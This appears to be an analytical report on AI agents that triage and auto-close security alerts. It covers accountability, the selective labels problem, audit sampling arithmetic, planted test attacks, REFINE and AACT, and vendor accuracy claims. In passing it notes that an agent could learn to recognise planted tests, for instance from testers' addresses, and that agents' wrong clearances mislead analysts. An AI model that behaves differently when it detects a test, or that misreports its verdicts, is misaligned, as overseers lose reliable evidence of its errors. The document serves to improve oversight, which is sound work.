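| The contract with the agent's supplier, listed in a register | DORA, Articles 28 and 30 |
| The agent's searches, results, instructions and model version | No explicit rule, but the bank can hardly establish the root cause without them |
| Who allowed the agent to close such alerts, and on what test results | No explicit rule, but management needs it to show that it controlled the risk |

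The record must also identify the agent as the one that closed the alert. In slides on agent identity, NIST (2026) warns that when agents use human credentials, non-repudiation is lost, meaning the ability to prove who did something. If the agent logged in under an analyst's account, the bank's records would show that the analyst closed an alert they never saw.

The bank answers to its supervisor and its customers. Under DORA, the bank's management body has ultimate responsibility for technology risk, and the bank remains fully responsible for its duties when it buys the service from a supplier. It may recover money from the supplier if their contract allows, so the contract should state what happens when the agent misses an attack. The bank cannot claim under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, because only natural persons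 can. If the supplier also runs the SOC, it may have separate duties under NIS2, but these do not replace the bank's.

The agent has no legal personality, and the analyst on shift made no decision. Inside the bank, the manager who approved automatic closure of such alerts is therefore responsible for explaining the closure, provided that the bank recorded who that was.

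## How can a SOC find the attacks its agent has wrongly closed?

A SOC learns whether an alert was a real attack only if somebody investigates it, and auto-closure saves work by skipping that investigation. In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day, the agent escalates nine of the ten attack alerts, and analysts confirm all nine. The SOC's records therefore show nine attacks, all caught, which looks like perfect recall. The tenth attack alert is among the 9,000 closed alerts and looks like the rest of them.

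Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a study of heart disease prediction, explains that it arises when an earlier decision determines which cases anyone checks. Medical researchers have long called a version of it verification bias. If only people who test positive get the definitive examination, a test that misses half of all cases can appear to miss none.

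According to D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, the harm from wrong closures stays hidden until investigators trace a breach back to its first sign and find it among the closed alerts. D3 Security sells a rival design, but the point applies to any agent that closes alerts on its own.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Counting how often an agent's verdict matches the analyst's is the easiest way to score it, but the result is no better than accuracy as a guide to missed attacks, even if the analyst is always right. An agent that closed every alert would match that analyst 99.9% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the agent in the example.

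An analyst's agreement with the agent is even weaker evidence that the verdict was right if the analyst saw that verdict first. Elastic says that in its own SOC, the agent posts a verdict and summary in the team's chat, and an analyst can press a "Close Case: AI Correct" button, which writes the closing notes and closes the case. The company counts a verdict as correct when it matches the analyst's closing reason, which is how it arrives at 92%. In Microsoft's phishing trial, 46% of analysts accepted a false clearance. If Elastic's analysts did so at the same rate, the company would count as errors only 54 of every 100 wrong clearances they reviewed.

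The closures also influence later verdicts. For each new alert, one of Elastic's agents reads how analysts closed the past 30 days of cases from the same rule, and is instructed that the analyst's choice "should be seen as the truth". This is a good way to teach an agent local knowledge, but a wrong clearance that an analyst accepts becomes evidence for clearing the next similar alert. Musquez, an automation engineer at Elastic, reports that the SOC decided to let AI close 12% of cases on its own. If no analyst judges those cases, an agreement rate can't cover them.

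Ndichu and colleagues see a similar danger in using closed alerts to adjust the detection rules themselves. They warn that the SOC could gradually silence more alerts than it should ("suppression drift") and develop blind spots that attackers control. For instance, an attacker could set off the same harmless-looking alert every day until the SOC stops raising it.

### What a random sample can find

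To learn about closures, a SOC has to reopen some that nobody had a reason to suspect. In 30 days the agent in the example closes 270,000 alerts, 30 of which are related to attacks. Auditing 1% of them means reinvestigating 2,700 alerts, which takes 450 hours at ten minutes each. Each missed attack has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so:

chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

In about three months out of four, the audit finds nothing. A clean result still puts a limit on the error rate. If a share p of all closures is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen closures are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

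p ≈ 3 ÷ n

For 2,700 alerts, that is 0.11%, or 300 of the 270,000 closures. The month contained only 300 attack alerts, so the clean audit alone can't rule out that the agent closed all of them. Analysts also confirmed 270 escalated attack alerts, so the SOC can say that recall is at least 270 ÷ (270 + 300), or 47%. That is a weak bound for 450 hours of work.

| Share of closures audited | Hours a month | Chance of finding any of the 30 | Missed attacks still plausible if none found | Recall is then at least |
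|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 450 | 26% | 300 | 47% |
| 5% | 2,250 | 79% | 60 | 82% |
| 10% | 4,500 | 96% | 30 | 90% |

The 10% audit takes almost as long as the 5,000 hours a month that analysts spend on the escalated alerts. An audit that finds a missed attack also gives only a rough estimate of the total. If a 1% audit finds one, the best estimate is 100 missed attacks that month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 560.

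Over a year, even a 1% sample has a 97% chance of including at least one of the 360 missed attacks. But the SOC can combine results from different months only if the agent, the network and the attackers stay much the same, and few SOCs will keep the same language model for a year.

The calculations also assume that auditors recognise every attack among the alerts they reopen. In Microsoft's trial, analysts who saw no verdict missed 17% of the planted attacks. If auditors miss attacks at that rate, the chance that a 1% audit finds any falls from 26% to 22%. Auditors who see the agent's verdict would probably do worse, so audits should be blind and include fresh searches.

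### Looking where mistakes are likely

A SOC can get more from the same 450 hours by sampling some kinds of closure more heavily, which is called stratified sampling. Suppose it puts 27,000 of the month's closures in a high-risk group and spends 2,160 of its 2,700 audits there. The other 540 go to the remaining 243,000 closures. The benefit depends on how well the SOC has guessed where the missed attacks are:

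| Missed attacks in the high-risk group | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 of 30 | 82% |
| 3 of 30 (no better than chance) | 27% |
| None | 6% |

A useless grouping does no harm here, since 27% is about what a simple random sample achieves, but a misleading one does much worse. The SOC therefore has to keep sampling the low-risk group and weight the results when it estimates the total. Each miss found in the high-risk group represents 12.5 closures, and each one found in the low-risk group represents 450.

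Alerts about administrator rights or critical servers belong in the high-risk group because a mistake there does the most damage. Closures after empty searches belong there too, because the ALERT-BENCH tests by Tsegai and colleagues showed that they are more likely to be wrong. But most of the wrong closures in those tests followed investigations that had found something, so empty searches can't be the only criterion. The risk-based scores that Uetz and colleagues tested would be another easy way to sort closures, and they don't depend on the agent's judgement.

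### How SOCs audit in practice

The best-documented audits use acceptance sampling, a factory method in which an inspector checks a few items from a batch and accepts or rejects the whole batch based on the number of defects. The standard ISO 2859-1 sets the sample sizes. Peters and Hencinski (2021) describe how Expel, a company that runs security operations for other organisations, applies this method to its analysts' work. About 500 alerts reach the analysts on a typical day, and two or three turn out to be security incidents. A program draws 20 alerts at random from the day and night shifts, and an inspector goes through a checklist for each. If the sample has more than four defects, that day's work fails the inspection.

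These inspections improved Expel's work. For example, they revealed that analysts investigated alerts from Amazon's cloud service inconsistently, and Expel then automated that investigation. Such an inconsistency affects many alerts, so inspectors can find it quickly in a small sample. But a single wrongly closed attack alert among 500 has only a 4% chance of being in the sample, and even if it were included, the day's work would still pass inspection with one defect. The sample also leaves out the millions of events that Expel's software filters out before an analyst sees them. A SOC that copied the scheme for a triage agent would have to sample the agent's closures as well as the alerts that reach people.

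*AI Analyses in the SOC* (Bortoluzzi, 2026) adapts the method to analyses written by AI at the security company InfoGuard. The company's software groups cases by sensor and criticality and selects some at random every week, picking critical cases more often. An overlooked serious incident falls into the strictest class of error, which has a very small tolerance, and good paperwork elsewhere can't offset it.

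Both of those rules suit triage agents well. The scheme also relaxes inspection after a run of good results, and may eventually accept some batches without a detailed check. That makes sense for common errors but is risky for rare ones. The agent in the example wrongly closes an attack alert every day, but three monthly 1% audits have a 40% chance of missing all of these alerts, and the SOC would then relax its inspections because of luck.

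A vendor's quality statistics can also measure the wrong thing. Tevet (2025) reports in *Quality Assurance in Intezer's Autonomous SOC* that Intezer's analysts review a random 5% of alerts, which is a serious effort, and that the company's quality measurements have a margin of error below 2%. But 2% is 20 times the share of attack alerts in the example. If the margin applies to overall accuracy, an agent could start closing every attack and its accuracy would stay within the margin. Dropzone AI tracks a more relevant measure, recall, as a rolling average, but measuring recall depends on finding missed attacks, and a 1% audit in the example would find about one every three months.

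PwC estimates that SOCs usually check about 10% of closed tickets, and it sells an AI agent that checks all of them against the client's written procedures. Expel's *How does SOC quality management balance speed and accuracy?* describes a similar move from random samples to AI-assisted review of all analysts' work. Reviewing everything is good for finding patterns, such as a phishing procedure that analysts apply inconsistently in a third of cases.

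An AI reviewer is less good at finding missed attacks, because a closure can follow every step of the procedure and still be wrong. The reviewing model may also share the triage agent's weaknesses. When AIDA missed a web scan because its search was too narrow, both of its reviewing roles approved the closure. An AI reviewer would be more useful for choosing which closures people should audit, as long as people also audit some that it doesn't flag.

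### Planting attacks

Random audits are inefficient because nearly every alert in them is harmless. A SOC can avoid this by staging attacks of its own and checking whether the agent escalates them. If the agent escalates all 60 of 60 planted attacks, the highest plausible miss rate p satisfies:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 5%

Recall for such attacks is then at least 95%, whereas the clean audit of 2,700 closures could show only that it was at least 47%. If the agent misses one of the 60, the minimum falls from 95% to about 92%.

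The guarantee covers only the kinds of attack the SOC plants. The SOC would learn nothing from 60 planted web scans about how the agent handles a stolen password. If the SOC instead plants ten attacks of each of six kinds and the agent catches them all, the guaranteed recall for any one kind is only 74%. Sixty alerts from a single staged intrusion are even weaker evidence, because an agent that misjudges the first may misjudge the rest for the same reason.

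Planted attacks also have to be realistic. If testers invent an alert with no matching activity, the agent will find no trace of an attack in the logs, so closing the alert would prove little. Testers need to perform the harmless equivalent of an attack on the real network. They should vary the machines, accounts and times they use, because an agent can learn to recognise a test. At Yang and colleagues' research centre, the hired testers' addresses alone were enough to identify their alerts. An agent that reads past cases could recognise tests the same way, so the SOC should keep its tests out of that history.

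### Working backwards from incidents

Real attacks provide examples that no tester would have thought of. After confirming an intrusion, a SOC can search its closed alerts for the machines, accounts and addresses involved. Expel recommends this search, and counts a closed alert as a false negative if it later turns out to belong to an incident. The same search is worth running whenever someone publishes a new list of attackers' addresses.

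A SOC can most easily find wrong closures in attacks that the agent partly caught. If an intrusion set off five alerts and the agent closed four, the fifth still exposes the attack, and the SOC then knows that the other four were wrongly closed. Expel also looks for "near misses", incidents that only one alert revealed, and adds detection rules to create more chances to catch a similar attack.

Extra alerts help less if the agent makes the same mistake on all of them. An agent with an independent 10% chance of closing each of five alerts would close all five in only one of every 100,000 attacks. But an agent that treats a server as safe because its name contains "backup" may close all five every time.

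A SOC can't measure its agent's overall miss rate from incidents, because they include only attacks that came to light. If the agent closes every alert from an intrusion, the SOC depends on someone else to notice it, as account owners sometimes did at the research centre. The SOC also has to keep closed alerts and their logs long enough to search them when it learns of an attack.

### Requiring perfect recall on past alerts

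A SOC can also test an agent on old alerts before letting it close new ones. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), a method developed at the Chinese technology company Baidu, makes this a strict condition. It writes and revises the instructions that tell a language model how to triage one type of alert.

REFINE starts with 100 past alerts and the verdicts that analysts gave them. A model reads them all and drafts the agent's instructions. The agent then triages batches of five alerts, and a second model revises the instructions based on the agent's mistakes, starting with missed attacks. REFINE keeps a revision only if recall on the batch does not fall and either recall or accuracy improves. Finally, it selects the most accurate version that catches every attack among the 100 alerts. If no version does, it deploys none and the alerts go to people.

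One run shows why the condition matters. It used 100 alerts about programs that access the part of Windows that stores login credentials, and eight of the alerts were threats. The first instructions caught all eight but also escalated 44 of the 92 harmless alerts, for an accuracy of 56%. Adding a rule about trusted local software raised accuracy to 86% but missed two threats. A later version reached 94% but missed one threat, a program with a valid signature and no identifying information. REFINE rejected that version for one that caught all eight threats with 91% accuracy.

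Chen and colleagues then tested the chosen instructions on 150 later alerts of each type, using the model DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column is calculated from their accuracy and recall figures.

| Type of alert | Past attack alerts (all caught) | Later attack alerts | Recall on later alerts | Later harmless alerts closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 50 | 66 | 100% | 34% |
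| Suspicious programs | 40 | 60 | 80.7% | 76% |
| Access to credentials | 8 | 19 | 100% | 47% |
| Contact with attackers' servers | 9 | 5 | 100% | 98% |

Recall held for three types and fell for the fourth, where the agent missed about 12 of 60 attack alerts. A perfect score on the past alerts was not strong evidence of high recall, especially where there were few attacks. If an agent catches all k attacks, the lowest plausible recall at 95% confidence is the k-th root of 0.05, which is 69% for eight attacks.

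Even 69% is generous, because the calculation assumes that the eight alerts were a fresh test, but REFINE had revised its instructions until they caught those alerts. For suspicious programs, catching all 40 alerts would normally imply a recall of at least 93%, but recall on the later alerts was 81%.

The strict condition did prevent worse results. Two other automatic revision methods without it caught only 49% and 58% of the later attacks in that category. However, the same model caught 77% without tailored instructions, so REFINE was only slightly safer there. REFINE helped more with credential access, where it raised recall on later alerts from 83% to 100%.

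REFINE treats the analysts' routine verdicts as the correct answers, so perfect recall means that the agent escalated everything the analysts had escalated. If the analysts had overlooked an attack, REFINE would have rewarded the agent for closing it.

### When the agent or the network changes

An audit result goes out of date as the network, the attackers and the agent change. CrowdStrike, which sells a triage agent, warns that an agent's accuracy will "inevitably drift" unless experts keep correcting it. The alerts about access to credentials show how quickly this can happen. Nearly all came from the same detection rule in both periods, but 87.7% of the later harmless alerts came from programs not seen before, such as newly installed security tools. In the run that Chen and colleagues analysed, the agent dismissed 87.5% of harmless alerts from familiar programs but 47.4% of those from new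 ones.

That drift was safe, since the agent escalated what it didn't recognise. It was also easy to notice, because analysts had to deal with the extra alerts. Drift towards escalating less shortens the queue, and a SOC might mistake that for an improvement.

REFINE starts the whole process again with recent alerts if a sample of auto-closed alerts contains even one missed attack, or if accuracy drops significantly. Chen and colleagues give neither a sample size nor results from live audits. Both conditions would be slow to trigger a restart in the running example. A 1% sample would meet the first condition in about one month out of four. The second would hardly respond to missed attacks. If the agent went from missing one attack a day to missing all ten, its accuracy would fall only from 90.08% to 89.99%.

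Starting again with recent alerts creates two further risks. First, if the recent records include the agent's own closures as correct answers, it will learn from its wrong closures as though they were right. Second, the new instructions no longer have to catch the old attacks that REFINE discards, and a recent window may contain only eight or nine others. REFINE discards old examples because some verdicts go out of date. For example, an attacker's address that once required escalation may be harmless after the firewall blocks it.

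Planted attacks are a good way to test the agent, because the SOC knows the right answer without relying on an analyst's past verdict. It can keep a fixed set and run it again whenever someone changes the model, the instructions or the data sources. If the agent misses an attack it used to catch, the SOC can withdraw its permission to close that type of alert.

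## Have deployments cut analysts' work without missing more attacks?

The best-documented deployment is AACT, which uses a fairly simple classifier and no language model. Sophos, a company that runs security operations for other organisations, trained the classifier on its own analysts' decisions. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) reports that over six months the system processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them before an analyst saw them, with a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

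### A classifier that copies analysts

AACT predicts whether an analyst would investigate an alert, without investigating it itself. It bases the prediction mainly on what analysts did with similar alerts over the past day, week and month. For example, if analysts have dismissed every "unfamiliar sign-in" warning at one customer for a month, the next one gets a low score and AACT closes it. But if analysts have just started investigating other alerts about the same account, the score rises and the alert may stay in the queue.

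To count AACT's mistakes, Sophos sends analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed. Each type of alert has an equal share of the sample, so rare types make up more of it than they would in a simple random sample. Sophos also leaves AACT's own closures out of the training data so that the classifier doesn't learn to repeat its own mistakes.

The 1.36% could be the share of alerts needing investigation that AACT missed, or the share of its closures that were wrong. Turcotte and colleagues use the first definition in their tests on past data. If it also applies to the live figure, recall was 98.6%. But a sample of closures most directly measures the second. In one six-month dataset from Sophos, AACT closed 728,834 alerts and analysts investigated 161,886. If 1.36% of those closures were wrong, AACT missed about 9,900 alerts and its recall was 94%. Under the first definition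 it missed about 2,200, though either result is good.

As in REFINE, the analysts' decisions serve as the correct answers, so AACT learns to close any kind of attack that they regularly dismiss. An analyst who checks the sample will probably dismiss such an attack again. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge wrong labels as a limitation. Sophos shows analysts AACT's score and the main reasons for it, and the account of the sampling doesn't mention hiding them, so the check may not be blind.

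In all but two of the cases where AACT wrongly closed an alert, the same event set off other alerts that it left for analysts, so they could still catch the attack. Both exceptions resulted from analysts' labelling mistakes. Two in six months is reassuringly few, though the count includes only misses that were discovered.

The 61% drop in alerts should save less than 61% of analysts' time, because AACT closes the alerts that analysts most predictably dismiss, and those are probably the quickest to read. Sophos reports that its time to notify customers fell noticeably, but gives no figure.

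*Carbon Filter* (2024) describes another production system without a triage agent, from an endpoint security vendor. It groups alerts by the command that triggered them. In a snapshot of hundreds of millions of customer alerts, it removed 82% of the false ones and misclassified at most 0.1% of the malicious ones. The 0.1% figure covers only alerts already identified as malicious, but it is still a high standard for a language model that costs far more per alert.

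### What happened at Microsoft's customers

Microsoft has studied its Security Copilot in working SOCs. The assistant summarises incidents, explains scripts, writes log queries and suggests responses. An analyst still closes each incident, so these studies examine whether Copilot speeds up analysts, not whether it can close incidents on its own.

*Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024) compared 89 organisations that adopted Copilot with 88 similar ones that did not, using 95,522 incidents. It took the change in the time to resolve an incident at the adopters and subtracted the change at the others over the same period, to remove trends that affect both groups, such as a wave of difficult attacks.

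In the first month after adoption, adopters were about 3% slower than the comparison suggests they would have been without it. They were 13% faster in the second month and 30% faster in the third. Only the third-month result was statistically significant, and only barely (p = 0.049). Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, runs from almost no improvement to about 51%.

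Selection effects make the 30% harder to interpret. Bono and colleagues matched organisations by industry, country and the Microsoft products they had bought, but could not see their budgets. A SOC that buys Copilot may also have hired analysts that quarter. The researchers point out that the organisations that expect to benefit most from Copilot are the most likely to buy it. The 30% therefore probably overstates what Copilot would do for other organisations. The main analysis also left out adopters that had run Copilot fewer than 200 times.

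The study measured time from when an analyst opened an incident, and its main analysis included only incidents resolved within 12 hours. It therefore does not cover alerts that nobody opened. If an analyst had closed a real attack as a false alarm after five minutes, the average resolution time would have improved.

*Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025) came closer to counting mistakes by measuring how often people reopened closed incidents. Reopenings were 68% less likely among adopters, but without the study's filters the reduction shrank to 18.9% and was not statistically significant (p = 0.137).

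Even a reliable fall in reopenings could mean either that analysts made fewer mistakes or that they noticed fewer of them. If an analyst closes a real attack because of a persuasive summary, and nobody has a reason to look again, the incident is never reopened and so isn't counted.

The same study found 23% fewer alerts per incident. Microsoft's *From Alert Fatigue to Proactive Defense*, a marketing document, attributes this to Copilot and suggests that it lets analysts stop attacks earlier. That is possible, but a change in detection rules could also reduce the number of alerts per incident. The researchers write that they cannot draw a firm causal conclusion because of unobserved differences between organisations.

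### A randomised study with simulated alerts

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) avoids the selection problem because it assigned analysts to groups at random. The alliance, a not-for-profit industry organisation, tested a product from its corporate member Dropzone AI. According to IT Brief New Zealand, researchers scored the work of 148 participants against model answers from experts. The alliance's own analysts interpreted the data, and Dropzone AI reportedly did not influence the findings.

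Dropzone AI describes a test in which participants investigated two simulated alerts. One group used the company's agent, while the other worked manually with AWS GuardDuty and Microsoft Sentinel. The group with the agent finished 45–61% faster and was 22–29% more accurate.

This is good evidence that an agent helps people investigate a suspicious alert. But the study focused on escalated alerts that need a person to validate a malicious finding, as quoted in Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025). It did not test what happens to the alerts that an agent clears. Microsoft's phishing trial did, and the agent's wrong clearances misled almost half the analysts. An agent can therefore help analysts investigate the alerts it flags and still mislead them about those it clears.

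### Where "98%" and "40 hours" come from

CrowdStrike (2025) announced that its agent, Charlotte AI Detection Triage, sorts alerts with over 98% accuracy and eliminates an average of more than 40 hours of manual work a week. Two footnotes to the announcement explain these figures.

The first defines accuracy as agreement with the decisions of CrowdStrike's own analysts. CrowdStrike also trained the agent on those analysts' past decisions, so the figure partly measures how well the agent imitates them. Imitating them is a reasonable goal if they are as good as CrowdStrike says, but agreement is a poor measure of missed attacks, for the same reasons as with Elastic's 92%.

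According to the second footnote, CrowdStrike multiplied the number of alerts the agent triaged by five minutes, the team's estimate of the time each would take, so forty hours corresponds to 480 alerts. No one timed the customers' analysts. Like Google's time savings, the forty hours may include work that nobody would have done, and the calculation leaves out time spent checking the agent. At that volume, the agent could close the alert for one real attack every week and still score 98%.

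The claimed saving also varies by source. The announcement gives an average of more than 40 hours, while a CrowdStrike executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025) promises "up to 40 hours". According to CrowdStrike's blog, the agent handles endpoint alerts, so none of these figures covers a SOC's whole queue.

Customer testimonials are even weaker evidence. A vice president at the IT services company CBTS says on Dropzone AI's website that the agent has taken over about 30–50% of CBTS's alert volume. The quotation includes no error rate, so it doesn't show whether the agent missed attacks among those alerts.

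### How many SOCs use AI?

*2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports on a survey of 444 practitioners by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Of their SOCs, 79% used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. In the other 43%, analysts used the tools without one. "AI" here includes chatbots and older classifiers, so the share with triage agents must be smaller than 79%.

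Satisfaction with AI is also modest. The Hacker News (2026) reports figures from SOC-CMM, a widely used model for assessing SOCs. About 10% of respondents said AI had delivered excellent value, 19% said good value, and 71% said some or no value. The use of AI agents had grown by 118% in a year, but this figure is hard to interpret without the starting level.

Several companies that sell AI for SOCs have run or commissioned surveys of their own:

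- Dropzone AI's appeared in November 2026, and Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, summarises it.
- Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* covers 250 security professionals.
- Crogl commissioned the Ponemon Institute to survey 649 practitioners in North America, as CIO Dive reports.
- Vectra AI surveyed 1,450 people worldwide, according to TechIntelPro (2026).

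| Sponsor | Reported use of AI | Alerts never examined | Alerts examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropzone AI | 39% in full production | 55% | 45% |
| Prophet Security | 40% in use, 56% evaluating or piloting | 28% | 72% |
| Crogl | 57% of organisations with a SOC | 63% | 37% |
| Vectra AI | – | 63% | 37% |

Dropzone AI's 39% figure covers tasks such as incident response and threat hunting, so it is not the share of SOCs that let an agent close alerts. The same percentage of respondents said they used AI for autonomous investigations, which is closer to that measure.

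Estimates of the share of alerts that go unexamined range from 28% to 63%. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between SOCs, and some may come from the surveys' wording, since "unaddressed" and "never investigated" may not mean the same thing. All four sponsors benefit if the number is high. I trust the surveys' finding that many alerts go unread, but not any particular percentage.

### The recall an agent has to beat

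Since overloaded teams leave many alerts unread, the right comparison is with what the team did before. Let s be the share of attack alerts that the team used to examine, r the agent's recall, and c the share of examined attack alerts that analysts recognise:

attacks caught before = s × c

attacks caught with the agent = r × c

If c stays the same and analysts examine everything the agent escalates, the agent catches more attacks whenever r is greater than s. The assumption about c is reasonable, since in Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts with an agent were no worse at recognising correctly flagged attacks than analysts without one.

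The difficulty is that s is the share of *attack* alerts examined, whereas the surveys ask about all alerts. The two are equal only if the team picks alerts at random. A team that starts with the most suspicious ones does better:

| How the team chose its alerts before | Attack alerts examined | Recall the agent must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of the queue, at random | 45% | 45% |
| A ranking that surfaces nine attack alerts in ten | 90% | 90% |
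| The top 10% by risk score, in one of Uetz and colleagues' datasets | 43 of 44 | 98% |

The title of *Alert fatigue is costing you*, by the vendor Intezer, says that a SOC misses 1% of real threats, which Intezer blames largely on low-severity alerts that nobody reads. If that is right, a SOC already catches 99% of threats, and an agent with 98% recall would make it less safe. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) reports that 60% of respondents to a Prophet Security survey said an alert nobody had investigated later became a serious incident. This suggests that SOCs miss more, but one such incident is enough for a "yes", so the 60% figure doesn't measure the share of attacks a SOC misses.

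The best agents would catch far more attacks than random reading. AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues designed, caught 96.9% of attack alerts in its main test, and the agent in *SIR-Bench* recognised 461 of 475 real attacks, or 97.1%. Both results are slightly below the 98% from the ranking test, but the three results come from different data and a difference of one point means little.

High recall also helps only if analysts can keep up with the escalations. The *SIR-Bench* agent escalated 85 of 319 harmless alerts. At that rate, a SOC with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them related to attacks, would receive about 2,670 escalations. A team that can examine 4,500 alerts a day could check them all, but a team that can examine 1,000 would reach only 37% of them. If it chose those at random, it would see about 36% of the attack alerts, compared with 97.1% if it could examine every escalation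 and 10% if it picked 1,000 alerts at random from the original queue.

Weaker agents may fail even the easy comparison. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated a SOC in which a language model judged alerts that another system had already filtered. The model cut false alarms from 32.7 a day to about three, but it also closed 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts whose evidence showed an attack, a recall of 47% to 64%. For 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the filter had detected, no alert remained in the queue.

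That simulation produced only about 76 alerts a day. A small team could read all of them, so a model would have to keep close to 100% of the detected attacks to be worth using. This model fell far short of that. At ten minutes per alert, it would save about five hours a day but lose roughly a third or more of the detected attacks.

A language model can also do worse than chance when it has too little information. *CT0* (2026) replayed 1.59 million alerts from test networks, merged them into 47,064 groups and used each method to select about a quarter of them for review. Ranking the groups by alert count kept 42.4% of those related to attacks. A model built for security work kept 6.0%, while random selection would have kept about 25%. The model was given only the type of alert and a rough count and could not search any logs, so this is evidence against judging alerts on that information alone,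 but not against using agents that investigate.

AACT did much better on alerts from the same collection, catching 91.0% of the attack alerts while removing 95% of the queue. A simple rule based on how often each type of alert had recently been malicious caught 87.6% with the same reduction. Both methods had a large advantage because the test gave them the correct label for every earlier alert within 16 minutes, including alerts they would have closed. In a real SOC, nobody would have labelled most of the closed alerts.

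Measuring recall per alert also overstates the agent's advantage if an intrusion sets off several alerts. A team that reads a random 45% of its alerts has a 95% chance of seeing at least one of five. An agent with 90% recall that makes the same mistake on all five hides the whole intrusion 10% of the time, so the team would have been slightly more likely to see one of the alerts without the agent, even though the agent's recall on individual alerts is twice as high.

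A SOC could test this directly by randomly assigning half its machines to the agent and half to the old queue, staging the same attacks on both, and counting the attacks caught and the analyst hours spent under each. None of the deployments described here did this.

### The work that moves elsewhere

An agent removes some work and creates other work, which vendors' figures usually leave out. CrowdStrike's 480 alerts a week make a convenient example. Suppose analysts glance at each verdict for a minute, reinvestigate 5% of the alerts at ten minutes each, and spend half a day a week adjusting the agent and telling it about changes on the network. The hours saved then depend on how many of those alerts the team used to read:

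| Hours a week | Team used to read 45% | Team used to read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Manual triage avoided | 18 | 40 |
| Glancing at the verdicts | −8 | −8 |
| Auditing a sample | −4 | −4 |
| Tuning and supplying context | −4 | −4 |
| Net saving | 2 | 24 |

These assumptions are invented, but the pattern should hold widely. The overloaded team saves almost no time, but the 264 alerts a week it used to ignore now get investigated, which may be worth more than saved hours. The team that read everything saves real time but runs the greater risk of missing more attacks, because the agent may now close alerts about real attacks that people would have examined.

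Setting up the agent takes work too. In the Crogl survey, 50% of respondents had difficulty fitting AI into existing workflows, and 49% said their data was too scattered and hard to standardise (TechSpective, 2026). Somebody has to connect the agent to the systems that hold facts such as a backup script's schedule, and keep those connections working.

In Prophet Security's survey, 72% of AI users had tried to build their own tools, but 46% of those had abandoned the result, replaced it with a commercial product or never got it into production. Builders were no more likely than AI users overall to report cutting investigation time by a quarter or more. Prophet Security sells the commercial alternative, so it has a reason to emphasise the failures, but even by its own figures 54% of the tools were still in use.

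Successful agents also take work to set up. The estimated saving per ticket in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* leaves out the researchers' work building the agent and the time analysts spent writing their own instructions for it.

Tailoring an agent to each kind of alert can be especially laborious. Sophos's alerts fell into 4,002 categories, of which 2,246 accounted for 99.8% of the volume. If each of those 2,246 needed 100 past verdicts, as in REFINE, covering them would take about 225,000 verdicts, and many categories may be too rare to supply 100. AACT avoids this work because it learns from decisions that analysts make anyway, and Sophos can retrain it in about 26 minutes. But analysts have to keep making those decisions, so Sophos can't automate all triage with AACT.

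Checking AI output is the easiest work to skip, because nothing visibly breaks without it. Crowley warns of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge". In the 43% of SOCs where analysts use AI outside any defined workflow, it may be nobody's job to check that output, and skipping the checks makes the time saved look larger.
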